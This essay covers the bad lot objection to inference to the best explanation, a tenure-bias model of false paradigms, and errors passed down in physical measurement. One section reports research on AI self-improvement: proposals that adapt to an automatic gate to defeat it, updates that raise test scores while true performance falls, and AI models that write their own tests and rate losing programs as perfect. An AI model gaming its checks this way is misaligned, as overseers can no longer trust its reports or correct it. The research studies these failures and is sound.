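A judge who wrongly believes that there are seven planets will put some answers in the wrong order. But even a judge who ranks every answer correctly will choose a false one if nobody has proposed the true answer. In 1989, Bas van Fraassen used this problem, in his "bad lot" objection, to criticize inference to the best explanation, the practice of believing whichever available theory best explains the evidence. Musgrave's argument from success depends on this practice.

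*Is the Bad Lot Objection Just Misguided?* (Schupbach 2013) quotes van Fraassen's argument that scientists can compare a theory only with rivals that someone has thought of, so the winner may be merely "the best of a bad lot". Believing a theory means at least thinking that it is probably true, so anyone who believes the winner because it won must already think that the truth is probably among the candidates, and winning is no evidence of that.

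Van Fraassen also thought that many theories nobody has formulated would explain the evidence at least as well as our best one. Most of them must be false, because they contradict one another, and he saw no reason to think ours was special. If there were a hundred such theories and at most one could be true, a theory picked at random from them would have at most a 1% chance of being true.

### Reliable judges, unreliable candidates

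Lipton (1993), in *Is the Best Good Enough?*, rebuilds the objection from two premises. His "ranking premise" is that scientists can reliably tell which of the theories they have thought of is most likely to be true, and know that they can, but can't tell how likely it is. His "no-privilege premise" is that they have no reason to think their way of coming up with theories is likely to produce a true one. If both premises hold, scientists can never have good reason to believe their best theory, even if it happens to be true. Lipton compares them to someone who expects Jones to win the Olympics, knowing only that Jones is the fastest miler in Britain.

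Few realists would claim that scientists rank theories this well. If they did, each new winner would be more likely to be true than the theory it replaced, and one might argue that science needs no other kind of progress. But Lipton concedes that practical decisions need more than a ranking. Before giving a drug with serious side effects, a doctor has to know how likely it is to work, not only that it is more likely to work than any other drug. The best drug may be worth the risk if it has a 90% chance of working and its nearest rival has a 60% chance, but probably not if the chances are 3% and 2%, though the ranking is the same in both cases. Scientists face a similar problem when they decide whether to develop their best theory or look for a better one.

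Ancient models of the sun show how well judges can rank candidates that share a large mistake. The sun seems to move faster along its yearly path in some months than in others. In the simplest earth-centred model, the sun moves at a steady speed around a circle centred on the earth, so it should never seem to speed up. In the second century BC, the Greek astronomer Hipparchus moved the circle's centre a little away from the earth, so that the sun would seem faster when it was closer to us. The table adds a third model with the best possible shift. The errors are for Hipparchus's time, assuming the rest of each model is correct.

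| Shift of the centre, as a share of the circle's radius | Largest error in the sun's direction | Change in the sun's distance, either side of the average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0° | None |
| 4.2% (Hipparchus) | 0.4° | 4.2% |
| 3.5% (best possible) | 0.01° | 3.5% |

Judges who compare these predictions with the sky will rank the models correctly for accuracy, and the predictions of the winner, Hipparchus's model, are almost perfect. But the model still has the sun circling the earth. It also gets the sun's distance wrong. The real distance varied by only about 1.8% either side of the average, and Hipparchus's model is farther from the truth about distance than the plain circle it beat. Observers who could measure only the sun's direction would not have discovered either mistake from the ranking.

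### Who is to blame for a bad lot

Schupbach argues that van Fraassen blames a method of inference for its inputs. From "if it rained, the street is wet" and "it rained", we can conclude that the street is wet. If it didn't rain, the conclusion may be false, but nobody blames logic for that. Schupbach thinks a bad set of candidate explanations is also a fault in the inputs, so if van Fraassen's objection worked against inference to the best explanation, it would work against every form of inference. He allows that the objection may still count against particular inferences, such as the ones scientific realists make.

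In *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, Dellsén answers with an example adapted from van Fraassen. Someone hears scratching and the patter of little feet in the wall, and some cheese disappears. They think of three explanations: an elaborate prank, hallucinations combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of the three, so the premises of the inference are true. But the conclusion that there was a prank is very probably false, because a mouse would explain everything better. The inference about the wet street, by contrast, never leads from true premises to a false conclusion.

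Dellsén shows that it is too generous to judge the method on the assumption that at least one candidate is true, as Schupbach might propose in reply. Suppose a source has proposed ten explanations and investigators have refuted nine. If we assume that one of the ten is true, we have to believe the tenth, even though nine failures are a good reason to distrust the source.

Dellsén's argument is stronger than Schupbach's, but Schupbach is right that judging candidates and proposing them are different tasks. A comparison loop can fail because of its proposers even if its judges never make a mistake.

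### A theory against its own negation

Lipton thinks judges can escape the objection by comparing two claims of which one must be true, such as "all planets move in ellipses" and "some planets don't". They then don't need to consider every possible theory. If they rank reliably, they will put the true claim first, and they will know that it is probably true, not just more likely than some rival.

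But this comparison requires knowledge that scientists lack under the no-privilege premise. Suppose the chances of three competing theories are 30%, 15% and 5%, which leaves 50% for theories that nobody has thought of. The leading theory beats both rivals but loses to its negation by 70% to 30%. If the unknown theories had only a 10% chance between them, and the known ones kept the same proportions, the leader would have a 54% chance and would beat its negation. The order of the known theories is the same in both cases.

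Dellsén objects that a negation usually isn't an explanation. Suppose you come home to find the lock broken, the furniture overturned and your valuables gone. A burglary would explain this, while the bare claim that there was no burglary explains nothing. If we compare the two as explanations, we will automatically prefer the burglary, but we would also prefer any far-fetched explanation to its own negation.

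Lipton anticipated the objection that judges can rank rival theories but can't rank a theory against its negation. He replied that ranking rivals already involves ranking negations. If theory A loses to a rival B that contradicts it, then "A is false" must also rank above A, because B implies that A is false. Dellsén points out that this shows only that losing theories rank below their negations. To show in the same way that a winning theory ranks above its negation, judges would have to rank a more detailed version of the winner above that negation. But judges who can't compare "there was a burglary" with "there was no burglary" can't compare "there was a burglary at three o'clock" with "there was no burglary" either.

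Scientists can sometimes test a claim against its negation, as Lipton says. Davey, in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, takes an example from Mayo's work on severe tests. Jean Perrin wanted to know whether something outside a liquid was making tiny particles in it jiggle. He argued that any outside cause would make the particles move in a coordinated pattern. His experiments would almost surely have detected such a pattern, but he found only uncoordinated motion. He could therefore reject outside causes, including ones nobody had thought of.

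But Perrin's test settled one limited question, not the truth of a whole theory. K. Brad Wray similarly thought that Lipton's method could at most establish a consequence of a theory, not the theory in all its details. Dellsén thinks Wray misreads Lipton, who put no limit on the theories he had in mind. Even so, the cases in which the method clearly works fit Wray's limit.

### Winners that would keep winning

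Many philosophers have responded to van Fraassen by requiring the best explanation to be good enough as well as better than its rivals. Dellsén complains that nobody has explained what "good enough" means. Davey arrives at a different requirement by looking at two kinds of bad lot.

"Easy" bad lots come from carelessness. In Davey's example, someone finds a mess in a shared kitchen and blames the flatmate they are angry with, without considering the other flatmate, who is just as likely to have made it. Davey's remedy is to count every explanation within easy reach as available, including those the person would think of when calmer or get from a friend or a textbook. Ptolemy's explanations of the heavens were available to the ancient Greeks, but Einstein's were not.

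"Hard" bad lots remain even after a thorough search. In the 1820s, physicists had no better explanation of many facts about light than Fresnel's theory, but they had good reason not to believe it yet, since it couldn't explain how various substances interact with light. Davey also imagines people who search a strange forest for Bigfoot by day and night, in different seasons and with hidden cameras, and find nothing. The best explanation is that Bigfoot isn't there, but if they know very little about the forest and its animals, they can't be confident that this will still be the best explanation after they learn more.

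Davey concludes that we may believe an explanation when we have good reason to think both that it is the best within easy reach and that it would remain so if scientists kept investigating freely. The investigation must be free because a dictator could keep a theory the best available by banning research, without making it any more believable. Severe tests can provide such a reason. When Newton's law of gravity led astronomers to Neptune, it became very unlikely that any rival, known or unknown, would explain the planets' orbits as well.

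This rule excludes bad lots but requires much more evidence. Davey admits that evidence strong enough to satisfy the rule might already be enough to believe the theory, in which case comparing it with rivals would add nothing.

A theory can also keep winning for a bad reason. The judges in the loop that stopped at 7 would keep preferring 7 through any number of free rounds, even if someone proposed 10 in every one, and they could correctly predict that 7 would keep winning. Davey offers his rule as an account of justified belief, and he thinks a belief can be justified without relying on a claim that winners are usually true. Whether continued success is a sign of truth depends on the judges' standards, and therefore on where those standards came from.

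### Beliefs inherited from earlier rounds

Lipton also replies to the objection that the standards scientists use to rank new theories depend on their background theories. These affect how scientists understand their instruments and describe their data, how plausible they find a new theory before testing it, and what they take the data to show about it. If most of these background theories were badly false, scientists would often rank a worse theory above a better one. Lipton infers that scientists who rank reliably must have background theories that are mostly close to the truth.

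He then asks how those theories got into the background. Scientists once proposed them as candidates and ranked them above their rivals, and today's winners will join the background too. So if scientists rank reliably, theories close to the truth must regularly have been among their candidates. But under the no-privilege premise, they have no reason to expect this. Lipton concludes that the two premises can't both be true, because scientists who know they rank reliably can infer that they are also good at thinking of theories.

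Skill at ranking can't make up for false background theories. Lipton shows this by imagining two isolated scientific communities that have been equally good at ranking. One was lucky enough to think of true theories, while the other thought only of wildly mistaken ones. If both now receive the same new theories, the lucky community will rank them better.

Dellsén thinks the argument uses "reliable" in two senses. It can mean that judges follow the evidence or that they put the truer theory first. In the 1920s, geologists had evidence that the continents couldn't move as fast as Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift required. They were right by that evidence to prefer the view that continents stay in place, so they were reliable in the first sense but not the second. Judges whose background theories are all false could also be reliable in the first sense, which is the only one van Fraassen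 granted to scientists. Wray's *The Argument from Underconsideration as Grounds for Anti-realism* (2008) similarly argues that the inconsistency disappears once we understand what anti-realists mean when they call scientists reliable.

Dellsén also questions whether scientists chose their background theories through earlier comparisons of this kind. Van Fraassen can say that inference to the best explanation is a philosopher's invention, and that scientists came to accept their theories in some other way.

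These replies defend van Fraassen's objection against the charge of contradiction, but they don't support the hope that comparison leads to the truth. A loop whose judges merely follow the evidence may still move away from the truth. It gets closer only if the judges usually rank the truer theory first, and, as Lipton says, whether they do depends on their background.

He does overstate how much of the background has to be right. Ancient astronomers believed that the earth stood still, but this didn't affect their ranking of the three models of the sun, because the sun's direction depends only on where the sun and the earth are relative to each other. If we keep the sun still and let the earth travel around the same shifted circle, every prediction is the same, and so is the ranking.

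A false belief about how far away the stars are did more harm. Ptolemy thought the sun was about 1,210 earth radii away and the stars about 20,000. At those distances, if the earth circled the sun, some stars would shift by about 3.5 degrees to either side of their average position during the year. That is seven times the width of the full moon, and nobody saw any shift. Judges who trusted Ptolemy's distances therefore had strong evidence against a moving earth. But even the nearest star is about 270,000 times as far away as the sun, and it shifts by less than one arcsecond. To defend a moving earth, Copernicus had to suppose the stars were much farther away than Ptolemy thought.

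The belief in a motionless earth did no harm in the first comparison because it affected every candidate equally, whereas the belief about the stars counted against only one side.

### The argument in reverse

Lipton argues that judges can be reliable only if their background theories are mostly right. Someone who trusts the judges can therefore infer that the theories are mostly right, while someone who doubts the theories can infer that the judges are unreliable.

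Mizrahi notes that Wray's version of the objection is about the abilities of scientists rather than sets of theories. According to Hudson's (2019) review of Wray's book *Resisting Scientific Realism*, Wray answers realists who reply as Lipton did by denying that scientists have the reliable background they would need, because they have so often accepted successful theories that turned out to be false. Ruhmkorff, in another review of the book, adds that Wray sees today's scientists as being in the same position as their predecessors, who also knew that their theories were more accurate than earlier ones.

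Wray's evidence is weaker than it looks, because a rejected theory can still contain much truth, as Fresnel's did. Background beliefs drawn from such theories might be good enough for many comparisons. But Lipton can't rule out Wray's conclusion by argument alone. He calls the role of the background "something of a two-edged sword" and accepts that scientists can't be completely reliable rankers, because that would require all their background beliefs to be true, and they keep changing them. He finds it more plausible that scientists have a knack for thinking of the truth than that they are as ignorant as a consistent critic would have to say. This is a reasonable opinion about our own scientists, but the members of his unlucky community could hold the same opinion about theirs.

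Judges who use their conclusions to check their evidence can become more or less accurate over several rounds. Suppose a liquid boils at 78 degrees, and one theory predicts 78 while its rival predicts 80. Judges with an accurate thermometer will choose the right theory, and can then use the boiling liquid to detect faulty thermometers. Judges whose thermometer reads 2 degrees too high will choose the wrong theory, though they follow their evidence exactly. They will then believe that the liquid boils at 80 and that their thermometer is accurate, and each mistaken belief will support the other. If someone brings them an accurate thermometer, it will read 78 in the boiling liquid, and they will reject it because its reading conflicts with both their old thermometer and their theory. If they set every new thermometer to read 80 in the boiling liquid, they will repeat the error in all their later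 comparisons.

Philosophers have often answered such worries by claiming that for any two rival theories, there are experiments whose method both theories support. Boyd (1983) describes this claim in *On the Current Status of the Issue of Scientific Realism*. He is a realist, but he thinks this answer fails to explain how methods that depend so heavily on theory can discover facts rather than construct them. The faulty thermometer illustrates a related problem. Supporters of both theories trust it, so the test is fair to both sides, but it still gives the wrong result.

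A false starting point doesn't always have this effect. The mercury thermometer inside Regnault's air thermometer did little harm, and in Fahrenheit's repeated experiment each round passed on only a fifth of the vessel's error to the next. An error persists when judges pass on all of it, and grows when each round adds to it.

Peirce said that inquiry would lead to the truth from any starting beliefs. For Lipton's unlucky community, this would require a result that its members couldn't use those beliefs to dismiss. The judges with the faulty thermometer might get such a result by testing it in melting ice. If it reads 2 degrees there, and they have independent reasons to trust melting ice as the zero mark, they can discover the fault without first giving up their theory of the boiling liquid.

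Dellsén suggests using winners more cautiously, with the best available explanation serving as a working hypothesis that guides further research but that we need not believe. This is close to Peirce's view of abduction, and it would give judges less reason to reject the accurate thermometer. But Lipton's background theories include those that scientists accept only tentatively, and a working hypothesis can still affect how people set their instruments and which results they check twice. Dellsén's advice protects later rounds only if someone goes back and tests the hypothesis by means that don't depend on it.

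## How much bias a self-renewing group of judges can bear

Scientific communities pass on beliefs partly by choosing who joins them. Established scientists train students and decide which of them get permanent jobs, and those who do later make the same decisions. If established scientists slightly favour candidates who share their views, supporters of a false theory might keep control of a field after a better theory appears.

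The economists Akerlof and Michaillat (2018) built a mathematical model in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences* to find out when this could happen. In the model, scientists compete for the same academic posts, and each holds one of two paradigms, Kuhn's term for the broad theories that guide research in a field. One paradigm describes the world better, but nobody knows which. Tenured scientists (those with permanent posts) train students, who adopt their teacher's paradigm and keep it for life. When a student comes up for tenure, a randomly chosen tenured scientist decides. Candidates who fail leave the field.

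### How the better paradigm gains or loses ground

The tenure decision is an imperfect test of a candidate's research. Scientists with the better paradigm produce better work on average, but luck and skill also matter. An unbiased evaluator has probability α of rejecting a candidate who holds the better paradigm and probability 1 − β of rejecting one who holds the worse paradigm. The second probability is the test's power, so β is the chance that a candidate with the worse paradigm gets tenure. Akerlof and Michaillat assume the power exceeds α, which gives candidates with the better paradigm at least a small advantage.

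The evaluators' bias, ε, is the same on both sides and changes how often they make each kind of mistake. If ε is 0.2, they make mistakes that help their own paradigm 20% more often and mistakes that hurt it 20% less often.

| Mistake | Evaluator with the better paradigm | Evaluator with the worse paradigm |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a candidate with the better paradigm | (1 − ε)α | (1 + ε)α |
| Giving tenure to a candidate with the worse paradigm | (1 − ε)β | (1 + ε)β |

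Let σ be the share of tenured scientists who hold the better paradigm. A candidate faces an evaluator from that side with probability σ, and one from the other side with probability 1 − σ. On average, then, bias multiplies both α and β by

σ(1 − ε) + (1 − σ)(1 + ε) = 1 + ε − 2εσ

Suppose each tenured scientist trains λ students a year, and a fraction δ of tenured scientists retire each year. The two groups then grow at these rates:

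better paradigm: λ[1 − α(1 + ε − 2εσ)] − δ

worse paradigm: λβ(1 + ε − 2εσ) − δ

The share σ changes at σ(1 − σ) times the difference between these rates. Retirement affects both groups equally, so δ cancels out, which leaves

dσ/dt = λσ(1 − σ)J(σ), where J(σ) = 1 − (α + β)(1 + ε − 2εσ)

J is the tenure rate of candidates with the better paradigm minus that of candidates with the worse one. The better paradigm becomes more common when J is positive and less common when it is negative.

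### Friedman's conjecture

In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman argued that a lack of experiments slows the elimination of false theories in the social sciences but does not prevent it. In the model, he is right if evaluators are unbiased. J is then 1 − α − β, which is always positive, so the better paradigm eventually takes over from any starting share. Lower power only slows this. Random error could stop progress in the earlier model of good and bad changes, but it does not here because good candidates become more common as the better paradigm spreads.

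Bias changes the outcome because it does the most damage when σ is close to zero and nearly every evaluator belongs to the other side. The better paradigm is still sure to win if power is at least

α + ε/(1 + ε)

If power is lower than this, the better paradigm loses whenever its share starts below

σ* = ½[1 − (1 − α − β)/((α + β)ε)]

For example, let α be 0.45, power 0.55 and ε 0.2. Then β is also 0.45, and σ* is about 0.22.

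| Share of posts held by the better paradigm | Its candidates who get tenure | The other side's candidates who get tenure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| 22% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 55% | 45% |
| 90% | 62.2% | 37.8% |

When the better paradigm holds 10% of the posts, its candidates do better work on average but get tenure less often, because nine out of ten evaluators are biased against them. The paradigm's share then shrinks further, which lowers the next candidates' chances. If power rises to 0.70, above the required level of about 0.62, the threshold disappears. A paradigm that still holds 10% of the posts would start to recover once power passed about 0.59.

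We can also rearrange the condition to find the largest bias that leaves the better paradigm sure to win:

ε = (1 − α − β)/(α + β)

With α at 0.45, this is about 11% when power is 0.55 and 33% when power is 0.70. If α and β add up to one half or less, the worse paradigm loses even at the largest bias the model allows (ε = 1). As power falls toward α, the test hardly distinguishes the candidates. σ* then rises toward one half, however small the bias, and whichever paradigm starts with a majority wins.

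Friedman also thought the "continued use and acceptance" of the assumption that firms maximise profits was evidence for it. Akerlof and Michaillat reply that a field can settle on the worse paradigm and keep using it, so lasting acceptance is not enough evidence.

### Beetles and economists

In *Beetles*, an earlier version of their paper, Akerlof and Michaillat (2017) compare scientists to flour beetles. In the 1950s and 1960s, entomologists at the University of Chicago put two species together in jars of flour. Each species could survive indefinitely on its own, but when they shared a jar one always died out, sometimes the one that did better alone. Adult flour beetles eat the other species' eggs more readily than their own, so as one species becomes more common, it destroys more of its rival's eggs. Later experimenters varied the starting numbers and found that a species was more likely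 to survive if it started with more beetles.

The beetles are good evidence that a bias of this kind can decide a contest, but they don't show how biased scientists are. For that, Akerlof and Michaillat cite studies in which academics favoured their own school of thought in hiring, peer review and grant awards. They also cite historical cases. In 1887 Uriel Crocker, a Boston lawyer, argued in an economics journal that an economy could have the capacity to produce more than people were able and willing to buy. A Harvard professor replied that the idea was plainly absurd, and economists dismissed such theories until the Great Depression. Michaillat, in *The Persistence of False Paradigms in Low-Power Sciences*, adds that economists can hardly run experiments on whole countries, which limits the power of tests in macroeconomics. In the medical cases, bloodletting and radical mastectomy, good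 evidence existed but played no part in deciding who could practise.

These cases fit the model loosely. Akerlof and Michaillat don't estimate α, β or ε for any of them, and Crocker had no students for economists to turn down. The cases make it plausible that bias and weak tests can protect a false theory, but they don't show that real fields have been below the threshold.

### If some scientists change their minds

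The assumption that nobody changes sides is the model's weakest point. Suppose each tenured scientist trains one candidate every 15 years, which keeps numbers roughly steady if half the candidates succeed and tenured careers last 30 years. With α at 0.45, power at 0.55 and no bias, the better paradigm would take about 660 years to go from 10% of the posts to 90%. Even if evaluators never made a mistake, it would take about 66 years. But according to the 2017 paper, chemists accepted Lavoisier's oxygen theory within a few years, so many of them must have changed their minds.

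Scientists have changed direction in recent years too. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed the careers of more than 5,000 machine-learning researchers through the rise of deep learning. Researchers who had been successful, or who belonged to established teams, adapted more slowly than others. Changing one's research topic is not the same as changing one's beliefs, but the finding suggests that loyalty to an old approach is a matter of degree, and that the people most likely to evaluate others may be among the slowest to change.

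In an extension of the 2017 model, Akerlof and Michaillat let some students join the side their teacher opposes. If enough students do this, the better paradigm eventually gains a majority, whatever its starting share. With the numbers in the table above, one such student for every 50 loyal ones is enough, and the better paradigm eventually holds about 97% of the posts. Students defect from both sides at the same rate, but when the better paradigm is small, most defectors come from the other side because it has more students. A small share of defectors can therefore free a field that bias would otherwise trap, but a field with more bias or weaker tests would need a larger share.

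Other changes to the model give less hopeful results. The worse paradigm can win without any bias if its supporters train more students. At α = 0.45 and power 0.55, training just over 22% more students than the other side would be enough. Akerlof and Michaillat also found that neither deciding by committee nor a stronger bias among the better paradigm's supporters guarantees that the better paradigm wins.

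The model has only two paradigms, and nobody proposes a third or revives a forgotten one, as Keynes revived an idea like Crocker's. The chances of tenure depend only on the evaluators' bias and how many evaluators each side has, so evidence never builds up. And because the model treats the number of scientists as continuous, the losing side never quite disappears, and a later rise in power can always rescue it. In a small field, however, the last supporter of the better paradigm might retire before the decisive experiment.

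### A proposal that depends on the verdict

Candidates in Akerlof and Michaillat's model don't adapt to their evaluators, but an AI system that proposes changes to its own code may, because it can often learn what the judge accepts. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that this adaptation makes a perfect automatic judge impossible.

Moser and colleagues call the judge a gate. It is a program that takes the current program and a proposed replacement, and always stops and either accepts or rejects the replacement. A perfect gate would accept every real improvement and nothing else. To keep the proof simple, they score a program 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise.

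Suppose a perfect gate exists. Let the current program, p, output 0, so that its score is 0. Now write a replacement, q, that does the following:

1. It runs the gate to find out whether the gate would accept q as a replacement for p.
2. If the gate would accept q, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate would reject q, it outputs 1.

If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is better than p. The gate is wrong either way, so no gate is perfect.

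To run the gate on itself, q needs a copy of its own code. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that such programs exist. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result is close to Rice's theorem, under which no program can decide every question of this kind about what other programs do. Their proof adds an explicit example of a proposal that is good if the gate rejects it and bad if the gate accepts it.

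Randomness doesn't help. Suppose a gate flips coins and is wrong at most a third of the time on any proposal. Another program could try every possible sequence of flips and accept whenever the gate accepts at least half the time. That program would be a perfect gate without any randomness, which the first proof rules out. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the troublesome proposal harder to find, but the proposal still exists. The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person.

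A gate can still avoid ever accepting a bad change. The simplest way is to reject everything. A more useful way is to accept only changes that come with a valid proof of improvement, though the gate will then miss infinitely many real improvements.

### Better test scores, worse programs

The impossibility result no longer holds if the gate judges programs by a test with a time limit and considers only a fixed number of proposals. The gate can then run every candidate and check which ones do better on the test. The trick with q fails because q would have to run the gate, which takes longer than the test allows, so q scores 0.

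But the gate is now reliable only about the test. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise the test score and lower the true score. For example, there might be ten tasks, each with a one-minute limit. The first program does all ten correctly but takes slightly too long on each, so its test score is 0. Each update brings one task under the time limit and breaks another.

| Updates accepted | Correct within a minute (test score) | Correct but slow | Wrong | Correct in total (true score) |
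|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

This is drift without bias or random error, since the gate applies its own test correctly to every update. After five updates the test score equals the true score, so someone who examined only the final program would conclude that the test was accurate. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit. A two-minute limit might have exposed the loss after the first update.

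### How much the worst cases matter in practice

The impossibility proof shows that every automatic gate fails on some proposal, but not that it fails often. A gate could be right about every proposal it ever receives. Failure becomes more likely when the proposer can learn to predict the gate, but even then a proposal as perverse as q is unlikely to appear by accident. Moser and colleagues say their theorems don't rule out self-improvement or useful gates.

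Drift is a more practical concern, because it requires only a test that misses something and updates that worsen what the test misses. The ten-task example is still extreme, since every update breaks a task. Real updates may improve both scores, and finding out how often they don't will take experiments.

Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, gave seven AI models ten rounds to improve programs that played five Atari video games, and had the models write the tests for their own programs. In all 35 combinations of model and game, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests, but 15 of the 35 played worse than a program making random moves. In the table-tennis game Pong, GPT-5.5 gave a perfect score to a program that lost by 21 points, the largest possible margin.

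Results improved when the researchers added a test that the models could neither see nor change. The test compared each new program with the current one, and the model learned only whether the new program had passed. In the game Breakout, this raised the average final score for each of the six models tested, from 7.9 to 30.0 for Gemini-3-Flash. But in one run the test accepted an update that raised the test score from 12.7 to 14.2 while true performance fell from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later candidates, so the program stayed at the lower level. An ordinary loop can therefore take the kind of step that Moser and colleagues constructed, even with an external check, though the check prevented many worse ones.

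Guo and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to any judge, including the evaluators in the tenure model. Let D be the largest difference between how often good and bad candidates produce any result the judge can observe. If good candidates pass an exam 60% of the time and bad ones 50%, and nothing else separates them better, D is 0.10. The quantity 1 − α − β can't exceed D, however carefully the judge weighs the evidence. So the better paradigm is sure to win only if the group's bias is at most D/(1 − D), which is about 11% when D is 0.10, as in the worked example. To tolerate more bias, the group needs evidence that separates the candidates better.

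Judges can't get around this limit by being stricter, because they then reject more good candidates too. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, calculates this trade-off for a gate that screens changes to an AI system for safety. In an example where safe and unsafe changes often look alike, a gate that accepts one in a million unsafe changes accepts only about 87 in a million safe ones. A gate that requires a mathematical proof of safety can accept many safe changes without accepting any unsafe ones.

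## Errors that scientists passed on to one another, and what ended them

Akerlof and Michaillat's model shows that a community could protect a false belief, but not how often real communities have done so or how they came to abandon it. The history of measurement is a good place to look for cases because we now know many physical constants far more accurately than earlier scientists did. We can therefore see how wrong each published value was and how closely the next one followed it.

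### Millikan's oil drops

In 1913 the American physicist Robert Millikan published a value of 1.592 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs for the charge of the electron, which he had measured by watching single drops of oil fall through air and then rise in an electric field. The modern value is 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2002, a reprint of their 1986 study) puts his error at 0.6%, three times the standard error he had estimated.

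As Richard Feynman told it, the next physicist to measure the electron's charge got a slightly higher value than Millikan's, the one after that got a slightly higher value still, and so on until they reached the right number. He thought physicists looked for mistakes when their result was far above Millikan's, and looked less hard when it was close.

SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) compares the story with published values. Here are some of them, in units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs:

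| Year | Experimenters | Method | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Millikan | Oil drops | 1.592 ± 0.003 |
| 1928 | Wadlund | X-rays | 1.592 ± 0.002 |
| 1929 | Bäcklin | X-rays | 1.599 ± 0.005 |
| 1931 | Bearden | X-rays | 1.603 ± 0.001 |
| 1935 | Bearden | X-rays | 1.6023 ± 0.0002 |
| 1936 | Bäcklin and Flemberg | Oil drops | 1.585 ± 0.003 |

These values don't rise gradually over a long series of experiments. The X-ray results went from Millikan's figure to slightly above the modern one in three years. SciPython finds only two experiments by other methods that seem tied to Millikan's value, and one of those has a margin of error that includes the modern value. Feynman may still be right about how some physicists behaved, because published values don't show which results they threw away.

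Most of Millikan's error came from his value for the viscosity of air, η, which measures how strongly air resists motion. He couldn't weigh a drop, so he calculated its radius, r, from the steady speed, v, at which it fell. At that speed the air's drag, which is proportional to ηrv, balances the drop's weight, which is proportional to r³. The radius is therefore proportional to √(ηv). The charge he calculated was proportional to η times this radius, and so to η^1.5. A viscosity 0.4% too low makes the charge 0.6% too low. Anyone who repeated the experiment with the same viscosity would repeat the error, however many drops they measured.

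The error also spread to other measurements. Physicists used Millikan's charge to calculate the number of atoms in a mole, used that number to calculate the spacing of atoms in crystals, and used the crystals to measure the wavelengths of X-rays. In the 1920s they learned to measure these wavelengths with a ruled grating, a plate with fine lines a known distance apart. They could then calculate the crystal spacing from the wavelength, and the number of atoms in a mole from the spacing. Depositing a mole of silver from a solution takes about 96,485 coulombs, at one electron per atom, so dividing that charge by the number of atoms gives the electron's charge without using the viscosity of air.

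### The speed of light

In the 1930s physicists replaced a nearly correct value for the speed of light with a worse one. In *The Velocity of Light*, the American surveyor Carl Aslakson gives average results for three periods. The last column compares them with the modern value, 299,792.458 km/s.

| Period | Average result (km/s) | Average stated error | Difference from the modern value |
|---|---|---|---|
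| 1879–1902 | 299,875 | ± 55 | +83 |
| 1924–1928 | 299,795 | ± 18 | +3 |
| 1935–1941 | 299,773 | ± 12.5 | −19 |

Raymond Birge, a physicist who compiled recommended values of constants, gave the speed of light as 299,796 ± 4 km/s in 1929. In 1934 he changed it to 299,776 ± 4 km/s, partly because of early results from a large experiment in California. This was drift, because the new value seemed better supported.

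Later experiments appeared to confirm it. *Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) quotes Birge's 1957 reflections on eight results by six investigators, who had used four different methods. The results agreed with one another about twice as well as their stated errors should have allowed. By Peirce's argument about different methods, this agreement should have been good evidence, but the experimenters knew the accepted value. Birge thought that each had looked for faults in the apparatus until the result came close to that value, and then stopped looking.

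For example, suppose the true value is 10 and the accepted value is 7. An apparatus has one fault that adds 4 to the reading and another that subtracts 3, so it reads 11. The experimenter looks for a fault and fixes the first one. The apparatus now reads 7, which matches the accepted value, so the experimenter stops looking and the second fault stays. The repair improved the apparatus but moved the reading from 1 above the true value to 3 below it.

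Experimenters have even abandoned correct results. Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes early measurements of the electron's g-factor, a magnetic property with a value of about 2. In 1915 Einstein and Wander de Haas expected a value of 1 and reported 1.02. Samuel Barnett had found 2.0 and 2.3 around the same time. After hearing of their result, he repeated his experiments and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4.

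Birge also made the speed of light look more certain than it was. He divided the California observations into good and bad, and calculated a standard error of 6 km/s from the good ones. According to Isaac, the spread of all the observations was about 13 km/s, which would have made the modern value much less surprising.

Radar helped expose the error. A radar operator finds a distance by timing a pulse and multiplying by the speed of light, so a speed 16.5 km/s too low makes a distance of 300 km come out about 16.5 metres short. British engineers noticed such discrepancies while guiding bombers by radar during the Second World War. Aslakson found them when he compared radar distances with ground surveys. He first checked his equipment and calculations, then worked out what speed would make the distances agree, and got 299,792.4 km/s. Mary Jane Camplair of the Army Map Service independently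 got 299,792.3 km/s.

The surveyors were in a weak position to challenge physicists. They had devised their own corrections for the effect of the atmosphere, and the error in the speed of light, about one part in 18,000, was not much larger than the usual estimate of a ground survey's error, one part in 25,000. Aslakson says that physicists finally accepted the change because the long-distance measurements agreed remarkably well with new laboratory ones. In Britain, Louis Essen had measured how radio waves resonate in a metal cylinder, and had said as early as 1943 that the accepted value was too low.

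The new values agreed so closely that some scientists became suspicious of them too. John O'Keefe suggested in 1951 that such clusters might reflect only "human unwillingness to fly in the face of constituted authority". But in 1957 an international radio union adopted a value of 299,792.5 km/s, which is almost exactly right. Close agreement can therefore result from copying or from accuracy, and it isn't possible to tell which from the numbers alone.

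### Margins of error that were too small

Henrion and Fischhoff studied several other constants and, according to Jeng, found that physicists had underestimated their errors for all but one. The exception was a ratio between two versions of the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, which experimenters knew should equal one. Their results clustered so tightly around one that the chance of this happening by luck was only 1 in 200.

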